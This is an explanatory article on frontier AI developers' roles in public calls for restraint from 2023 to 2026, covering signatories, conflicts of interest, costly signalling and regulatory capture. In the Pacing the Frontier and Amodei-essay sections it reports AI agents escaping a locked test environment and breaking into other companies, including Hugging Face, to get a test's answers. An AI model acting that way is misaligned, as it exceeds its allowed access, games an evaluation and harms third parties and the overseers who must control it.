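# AI Developers in Public Calls for Restraint and on Governance Advisory Bodies

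## What taking part means, and why credibility is disputed

Frontier developers, or labs for short, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable AI systems. They also take part in deciding how governments should limit those systems. Their staff sign open letters, advise ministers, help write technical standards and comment on draft rules. People disagree about how far to trust the results, because those with the closest view of the technology also earn their living from it.

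In July 2026 more than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning worth heeding, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A suspicious reader may give the statement less weight because the signers asked no company to slow down now, and their pay and shares depend on the companies doing well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

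*Pacing the Frontier* is a call for restraint, a public statement that asks developers to stop or slow AI development, or asks governments to make slowing possible. Some calls seek a moratorium, an agreed halt to a specified activity for a set time or until some condition is met. The July signers wanted the means to pace development, which would involve limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting them.

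### Forms of participation

Signing a letter is the most visible way for a developer or its staff to take part, and one of the cheapest.

| Form | What it costs the participant | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Personal signature | Minutes of time; perhaps some goodwill at work | Nobody |
| Company endorsement | Reputation, if the company later acts otherwise | Nothing in law, unless a contract or statute takes it up |
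| Seat on an advisory body | Staff time | Nobody; the government may ignore the advice |
| Place on a standards committee | Expert time, often over years | Companies that adopt the standard, and others if a law refers to it |
| Comment on a proposed rule | Drafting time | The agency must consider it but need not follow it |
| Move into government | Often salary, and shares the official may have to sell | The official, through ethics rules; the former employer stays free |
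| Resignation | Pay and any shares not yet earned | Only the person who leaves |

The forms of participation that get the most publicity tend to have the least binding force. A petition with a thousand names makes the news but obliges nobody to act. A committee that settles how companies must test a model can meet for years without press coverage, though its text may eventually acquire legal force. Comments on proposed US rules fall somewhere between. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 854 federal rules by a scholar named Love, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a public comment.

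The rows are also not always distinct. *Pacing the Frontier* labels its signers' comments as personal, but one signer, Dario Amodei, is Anthropic's chief executive. Outsiders can hardly tell his personal signature from a company endorsement, while Anthropic can still treat it as only a personal signature.

The legal consequences of a claim also depend on its form. An employee who posts online that AI might kill everyone runs little legal risk. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had to describe that danger to the US securities regulator when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Even so, a prospectus is poor evidence of what executives believe, because the law punishes leaving out a risk more readily than exaggerating one, and lawyers therefore list whatever they can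 think of.

### Insiders and outside experts

An insider is someone who works for a frontier developer or holds a financial stake in one. An outside expert has relevant knowledge and does not work for, hold equity in or receive funding from any frontier developer. The distinction matters because insiders have a conflict of interest when asked for impartial judgement, since they stand to gain or lose by the answer.

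*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies guide written for American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. The conflict exists whether or not the person gives way to that influence, so the term should not be taken as an accusation. A lab employee who advises a ministry on licensing large training runs has a conflict even if the advice is honest. The guide also explains that asking to be judged on one's advice rather than one's shares is a weak reply, because outsiders can rarely establish a motive and those competent to judge the advice may find out that it was bad only after the damage is done.

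The committee listed professional advancement and recognition, along with money, as interests that can sway a judgement. It explained that policies concentrate on money largely because it is easier to measure. Outside experts can have these other interests too, since a professor who has built a career on warning of catastrophe, or on mocking such warnings, has something to lose by changing sides.

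Some academics also work for AI companies. Dawn Song and Boaz Barak both appear among the July signatories under a company's name. Song is listed as a vice president at Meta, and Barak is listed under OpenAI. An academic with even a part-time post at an AI company is an insider for as long as the post lasts, but a newspaper may identify the same person only by their university.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how often such ties go undisclosed in social media research. They took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a link recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period, but only 13% of the articles included a declaration of competing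 interests. The team counted past collaboration with company staff as a link, which is a looser test than pay or shares, so the 49% would be lower under the definition of an insider given above. On the other hand, public records missed most company funding wherever the team could check them against a journal editor's CV. The rates may differ in AI, but a university affiliation does not establish that someone is an outside expert.

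The independence of an evaluator who needs a lab's permission to do the work is harder to judge. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has staff working inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with employee-like access who check a developer's safety practices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The need for access can create operational dependence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot weigh it.

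Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority and partly because of friendships. METR had written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Researchers have no settled custom for disclosing such ties. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that scientists generally know to report payments and stocks, but differ over whether to declare special access to a company's data. A disclosure checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is stricter and covers free access to models, past jobs and relatives at a company, as well as shares and funding. The sensible course is to count an evaluator without pay or equity from a lab as an outside expert, and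 to state the evaluator's dependence on access whenever it could have shaped a finding.

Some people leave a developer but keep their shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, or become his to keep. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic (*Scoop*, 2026). He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he remains an insider even though he no longer works for either company. A general slowdown would probably hurt OpenAI's shares, so on that subject he was speaking against his own financial interest. The same shares would be a reason to treat his views with caution on a question where the interests of OpenAI and Anthropic conflict.

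### Sincerity, knowledge and follow-through

Calling speakers "credible" can mean that they believe what they say, that they are in a position to know, or that they will act as their words imply. People arguing about developers' credibility often switch between these meanings, and evidence that a developer is credible in one sense may be no evidence that it is credible in another.

The shares Coxon lost by resigning are good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but they are no evidence that his forecast is right, since a person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. In his resignation post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the fear inside the labs was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives voice more of it in private than in the press. That is one man's account of private conversations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment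 science at Anthropic and had not resigned, publicly agreed with him.

Insiders' greatest advantage is knowledge, since they see unreleased models and internal incidents. Anthropic implicitly acknowledged this when it gave METR its access to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. An engineer who watches a model write its successor's code learns a lot about the pace of research, but very little about whether governments could verify an international agreement. An arms-control specialist with no lab connection may well know more about verification, which is what the July signers asked for help with.

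Whether a call for restraint is followed through depends on future decisions, often made by someone other than the speaker. A researcher who signs a letter does not control the company's training schedule. Even an executive who does may feel unable to act alone, because a lab that slows by itself can lose ground to rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a credible commitment as a pledge that others believe the maker will keep. They write about states, but two of the difficulties they describe readily apply to companies. Intentions change as staff turn over or as power grows, and a penalty that restrains someone today may look trivial compared with what they could gain later. A lab might sincerely promise to slow down, then abandon the promise once it is well ahead.

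Economists and political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Altman's remark to reporters in July 2026 that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest" comes close, since he gave no date, threshold or step that OpenAI would take. Cheap talk can be true, but a bluffer could say the same thing just as easily. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science study, traces failures of credibility, including some that end in war, to private information that people cannot credibly convey.

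A costly signal is the usual remedy: an act that shows belief because someone without the belief would be unlikely to pay its price. Suppose that being believed is worth an amount *B* to a bluffer. A signal with price *c* separates the sincere from the bluffers only if *c* is greater than *B*, while sincere speakers still think it worth paying. Coxon's forfeited equity is an example. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, sort the costs into four kinds and apply each to AI:

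- Tying hands means making a public promise that will embarrass the speaker if broken, such as a commitment to test models.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a company or government builds testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall later and repeatedly, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs fall at the start too, but the payer can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

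Most company endorsements depend for their credibility on the penalty the company would face for breaking them. Patell and Guest argue that this penalty must exceed what even someone with bad intentions would gain by breaking the promise. If a lab expects a decisive lead to be worth trillions of dollars, a week of bad headlines will not be a large enough penalty.

### When influence becomes capture

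Advisory groups and standards committees also raise the worry of regulatory capture, because their members can change the rules as well as talk about them. Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they govern instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the classic statement of this idea, made by the economist George Stigler in 1971, that industries acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. For example, large labs might persuade a legislature to require a licence so expensive that small rivals give up, with no gain in safety.

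In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. A lab employee's presence on a committee is therefore not proof of capture, and some industry involvement is useful because regulators lack technical expertise. In early 2024, the team held 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think that US policy had been captured by then. The majority feared weak rules, or no rules at all, more than the heavy licensing described in the classic account of capture. They also named 14 different goals that regulation ought to serve. This range explains why charges of capture are so hard to settle, since people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about whether a policy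 goes against it.

Firms might also capture a regulator by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. The business category covers far more than frontier developers, and written comments are only one channel of influence alongside lobbying and testimony. Still, if the labs' special knowledge gives them power over regulators, that power probably doesn't come from citations in public comments.

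### Three views of developers' participation

Those who welcome developers' support, as Johnston did in July, argue that a warning is more credible when it comes from rival companies' own experts, who know the systems and would profit from silence. Others hold that labs take part chiefly to protect their own position. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes this charge about the companies' hold over regulation, and a similar worry about large technology firms is one reason Dickinson wants legal changes for new technology to be rare and modest. A third group takes the fears of lab staff at face value and concludes that people who hold them should demand much more than a petition does, or leave.

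## The public calls of 2023 to 2026: who signed and what they asked

All three views draw on the same five documents: four petitions and an essay by one chief executive, whose rivals endorsed it within hours. The documents differed a great deal in what they asked for and in who signed or endorsed them, though a headline could describe any of them as AI leaders calling for caution.

### The pause letter, March 2023

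*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on every AI lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month. The institute is a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly.

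"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also called on labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers could go on improving existing models in the meantime. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and added, "That point is now."

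Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The total had reached 27,565 by 5 May and later rose to 31,810. The selection of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute published that May is mostly academics, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computing, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. It also includes three research scientists at DeepMind: Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, who had co-founded the institute. Nobody in the selection worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, although less prominent employees may be in the full list.

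Elon Musk signed the call for a pause as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, a few months before he publicly launched his own frontier developer, xAI. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made a popular image generator, was the best-known signatory who already ran an AI company.

The totals should be treated with some caution. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted in its FAQ that the letter had leaked before its planned release and that people had maliciously added false names. It then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also acknowledged that some signatories disagreed with parts of the text, so signing did not mean supporting every clause.

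No leading lab announced the pause. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which reproduces an encyclopedia article on the letter, reports that governments treated AI with new urgency while the companies kept accelerating. The letter had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to pause, but no one who ran them had publicly supported it.

### The extinction statement, May 2023

Two months later, AI company leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, and noted that Meta's leaders had not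 signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so its list is more reliable than the early versions of the pause letter's list.

Many of the labs' most senior scientists signed as well, including Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The list also identifies two signatories as co-founders of xAI. Bengio and Russell, who had wanted a pause in March, signed alongside executives who had not wanted one.

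This was possible because the sentence made no specific request. It named no government or company, proposed no action and set no date. A minister could have acted on it by funding safety research while the labs trained larger models as fast as before. Strictly speaking, it was not a call for restraint. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023, and he could sincerely sign the sentence while holding that opinion.

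The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the worst dangers of AI, and that it aimed to create common knowledge of how many experts took those dangers seriously. Common knowledge requires more than many people privately agreeing. Each person also has to know that the others agree, and know that the others know it. Famous signatories serve that purpose well, and a detailed demand would have driven some of them away.

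The list also shows how quickly outside experts can become insiders. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan both signed as professors at Berkeley. By July 2026, Song had her post at Meta and Dragan was a vice president at Google. Their later jobs don't discredit what they signed in 2023, but it would be out of date to cite them as independent voices today.

Neither of the 2023 documents led directly to another large petition for restraint. The *Right to Warn* letter of 2024, from current and former lab employees, concerned their freedom to speak about risks and did not ask for slower development.

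### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further than its pause letter, which had asked for six months. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities across nearly all intellectual work. Governments would lift the ban only once there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The ban had no end date and could become permanent if either condition was never met.

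Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement, and 134,015 people eventually did, more than four times as many as had signed the pause letter. Hardly any worked at a leading lab. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked the list for current employees of eight developers and found six from Anthropic, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI, none of them in their company's leadership. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had none. The institute had an interest in the result because the petition was its own, but a low count does little to promote the petition.

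Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company z.AI, was the one head of a developer who signed. His signature is evidence that people running AI companies will sometimes endorse a strong demand. A ban at the frontier would probably hurt a company that is catching up less than it would hurt the leaders, but nothing public establishes that this was his reason.

Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed notable absentees, including Altman, Amodei and Musk. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had not signed either. Musk's absence is the most telling, since he had signed the same institute's milder letter before he owned an AI company. He may have changed his mind for reasons unrelated to the company, such as believing the first letter had failed.

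### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, which no other frontier lab had explicitly done before, according to Axios. It also disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was using to evaluate them.

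A week later, on 28 July, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that if they do, capabilities could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", they argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. The signers therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to produce the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

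The text contains no limit on training, no threshold for slowing down and no statement that the time to slow down has come. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

The limited request let people with quite different opinions sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required coordinating to slow it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Mowshowitz collected these comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and praised the drafting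 because he thought the letter asked for about as much as it could without losing important names. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants development stopped, called the letter "softpedaling".

#### Who signed

News reports differ on the number of signatories because it kept rising. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gave the launch figure. The total was 1,224 when OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 at the start of August. Sutskever, by then at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, was among them.

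A copy of the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, almost a quarter of the total, who are identified only by employer. The anonymous signatories may have feared trouble at work if they signed publicly. Outsiders cannot tell how senior they were or what they worked on. The named signatories include recruiters and salespeople, who may know little more about unreleased models than a well-informed outsider.

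Senior leaders at several AI developers nonetheless signed the statement. Amodei signed with several of Anthropic's co-founders, including Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the first twenty names on the list. Krakovna and Kenton, who had asked for a six-month halt in 2023, also signed this milder statement, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic less than two months later.

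Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition in careful terms. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition and cited its own research on AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the one conspicuous absence among the leading American developers.

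The AI researcher Andrew Trask tried to work out what share of each company's employees had signed. On the evening of 28 July, he searched the statement's website for company names and took each company's headcount from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers on launch-day copy | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
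| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted | Not known |

The signature counts look reliable, since the launch-day copy gives similar figures. The LinkedIn numbers are less reliable because people choose which employer to list, so the totals may include contractors and former staff and will miss employees without profiles. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably too large for such errors to explain. OpenAI's 350 signers would make up 9.8% of its workforce only if it employed about 3,600 people, roughly a third of the number LinkedIn shows.

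The Google row has a worse problem because its signers and its headcount may cover different groups. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that number can only describe DeepMind or something close to it. But the signers include Google employees from outside DeepMind, among them a security officer in its cloud business. If Trask divided signers from all of Google by DeepMind's staff alone, his 1.9% is too high for DeepMind and many times too high for Google.

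These shares do not measure opposition, because the website had been public for a day and employees who had not signed might have been on holiday, afraid of a manager or unaware of the petition. Still, about 96% of the people in Trask's three rows had not signed. "AI workers want a way to slow down" is therefore a claim about a minority of them, though that minority includes many of the people who direct the research.

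#### Meta on both sides

In his comment on the statement, Zhao warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". His chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a very different argument in *The Wall Street Journal* on the day Zhao signed. Zuckerberg wrote that the important question about superintelligence was who would have access to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He contrasted control by a few institutions with a tool for everyone. Semafor reported that he was surprised discussion of the subject was "so filled with doom".

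Zuckerberg went further in an interview with *The New York Times*. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) summarises the interview, in which he complained that other labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said the debate needed voices of realism. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, but that signature did not reflect Zuckerberg's position.

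OpenAI's position was less contradictory but still hard to interpret. Four days before the statement, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had won support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for a letter in favour of open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. A company can consistently support both open models and the option to slow down, but every powerful model released this way would be beyond the control of a future pacing agreement.

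### Amodei's essay and the political reply, September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, in the same week that news broke of Coxon's resignation, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should now improve their models more slowly. In July, Amodei had signed a request only for the option to slow down.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and he did not treat the break-in as one rival's failure.

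Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
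3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let others observe it. The limits on speed come in the second step and depend on competitors and governments. This follows from his view that one company cannot safely slow down by itself, but it also left Anthropic free to continue at its existing pace if nobody joined it.

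Amodei also explains in the essay why he rejected a pause in 2023. He had always wanted to know what developers would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks that current models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use it well.

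The pause letter proposed using the time to write and audit safety protocols. Amodei's objection works only if those protocols would have been of little use without more capable models to test them on. That is plausible for the problems he has in mind, such as models that deceive their testers. The objection is weaker against the letter's other proposals, since a government could have set up a regulator or started tracking large computing clusters in 2023 without such models. A sceptic could also point out that he came to support slowing down when his company was at the front. He wrote that developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, so he was not offering to give up his company's position, though this doesn't show that he is insincere.

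#### The rivals agree

Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that Altman replied on X that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". The four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, included Google's leaders among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. In July, a Google researcher had already cited Hassabis as publicly supporting the ability to slow down.

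With this, Musk returned to his March 2023 position, now as the owner of a competitor. His three words included no commitment about xAI's training. Altman offered slightly more, telling Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's public share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and that company officials had discussed pausing tests, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The delay may be costly to OpenAI's investors, but it does not in itself slow the development of any model.

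#### Washington refuses

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed them on unnamed "negative forces". He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". In the same post, he boasted of the criminal and regulatory power he already had over the companies (reproduced in Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

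He had used some of that power over the summer, when his administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. He therefore objected to a general slowdown, but not to the government holding back particular models when it chose to.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also opposed a moratorium because he expected China to overtake the United States during one. He wanted the technology companies to take the lead on safety, although they had just told Washington that they could not manage this part of it alone.

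Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the most pointed reply, telling Altman and Amodei to "go ahead." He wrote that he had not seen what they saw in their labs, but would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He told them, however, to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He also doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, since a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack could face enormous claims for damages.

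Sacks had found the weak point in the July statement and the September essay, since the speakers control the development they want slowed. The developers answer that a lab slowing alone would hand the lead to a less careful one, and the danger would arrive anyway. That answer is reasonable if the next lab is close behind. It is less persuasive once the heads of the nearest American rivals have all said in public that they agree, because they could at least announce what each would do if the others did the same. Amodei's warning about legal obstacles is relevant here, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Sacks's point about liability does little to rebut the developers' warning of danger, because a company has reason to fear such claims only if its models could really do the damage.

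Developers' support therefore did not persuade the government they addressed. Their status as insiders gave opponents another argument against them, but it may not have decided the outcome. Trump and Johnson both mainly cited competition with China, and they could have given the same answer to a petition signed only by professors. Amodei tried again in November with a second essay, on principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

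### Do calls with more developers behind them ask for less?

| Call | Request | Names | Heads of developers | Other developer staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training above GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | None from a leading lab among prominent signatories | Three DeepMind researchers among prominent signatories |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hundreds | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Many senior scientists |
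| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met | 134,015 | z.AI | Fifteen at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Build the tools that would make slowing possible | 1,324 by early August | Anthropic; OpenAI endorsed as a company | Nearly all signers |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slow the growth of capabilities, mostly by agreement | One author | Anthropic, with agreement from OpenAI and xAI | Not a petition |

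Of the four petitions, the two that demanded a stop had almost no signatories from the leading American labs. Three chief executives signed the one-sentence statement, which asked nothing specific of anyone, and more than a thousand employees signed the request for preparations. This pattern lends some support to the suspicion that petitions get developers' signatures by demanding less.

However, this pattern depends on whether one counts executives or employees. The extinction statement had the most chief executives among its signatories, but far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which made a more definite request. Zhang's signature on the strongest demand is another exception, though a small one.

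Amodei's essay fits the pattern least well. It asked for slower progress, much more than the July statement had, and the heads of two rival companies agreed with it the same day. One could reply that agreeing in a social media post is easier than signing a text, and that the essay committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. In that case the pattern concerns what developers will commit to, and the petitions are weak evidence of that because none of them committed signers to anything.

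Even a perfect pattern in so few cases would be weak evidence. If the strength of a petition's demands had no relation to its support among developers, ranking four petitions by each would still produce exactly opposite orders one time in 24. Support can also be measured in several ways, and choosing the measure after seeing the results makes such a pattern more likely. The five calls are not independent either, because many people signed more than one and later drafters could learn from earlier attempts.

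The direction of causation is just as uncertain. Developers may have weakened a text before signing it, and Altman did say that OpenAI helped with the wording in July. Organisers may have chosen mild wording to attract developers. Or developers may have signed the weak petitions and ignored the strong ones without influencing either. The rules for signing also affected who signed. *Pacing the Frontier* was a statement by employees of AI companies, whereas the Future of Life Institute invited everyone to sign.

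The most informative comparison is within Anthropic, where six employees had signed the demand for a ban by November 2025 and 533 had signed the request for pacing tools by the end of its first day in July 2026. Much of the workforce was presumably the same, which suggests that the difference in the request mattered a great deal. Other changes may also explain the increase. In those months, Claude had come to write most of the company's code and OpenAI's agents had broken into other firms. Anthropic's employees also saw that their chief executive had signed the second request but not the first.

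## The view that developers' support makes a call more credible

People who welcomed the July statement rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put together from their comments, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Insiders see unreleased systems and internal incidents that outsiders cannot.
2. Insiders who ask for AI to slow down are speaking against their commercial interest.
3. By signing together, they make it common knowledge that rivals would also accept a limit.
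4. A limit that developers helped to design is more likely to work, and developers are more likely to obey it.

A call for restraint therefore deserves more belief, and is more likely to succeed, when developers support it than when only outside experts do.

### What insiders can see

According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost twenty years. Most outsiders could not have discovered this themselves because they had no access to the model.

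Several signers of *Pacing the Frontier* gave reasons of this kind. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment. By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, according to more than two dozen sources cited by Axios (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Some of the debate was about whether to train new models at all.

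Outsiders, however, have to take most of this on trust. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, pointed out that the July statement contained no conclusive evidence to convince lawmakers about the risks or the speed of development. Mowshowitz replied that including such evidence would have been a serious mistake in a short statement meant for many signers. He thought the signatures were themselves evidence, because they showed that many employees expected automated AI research to speed up soon and were terrified of the consequences.

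His reply shows what the staff expect, but they could be wrong. Inside knowledge is most valuable when it concerns a past event that others can examine. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Amodei cited its findings when he described how OpenAI's agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody can investigate his forecast that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within a year, because it hasn't happened yet, though his access to unreleased models may make him a better forecaster than most people.

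### Asking to be slowed

When he signed, Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big training gains were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder to find. His employer would normally consider a shortage of such gains bad news. Supporters find such remarks persuasive because someone who only wanted to sell AI would have no obvious reason to make them.

David Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is unconvinced that developers' support makes a call more credible. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the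 public.

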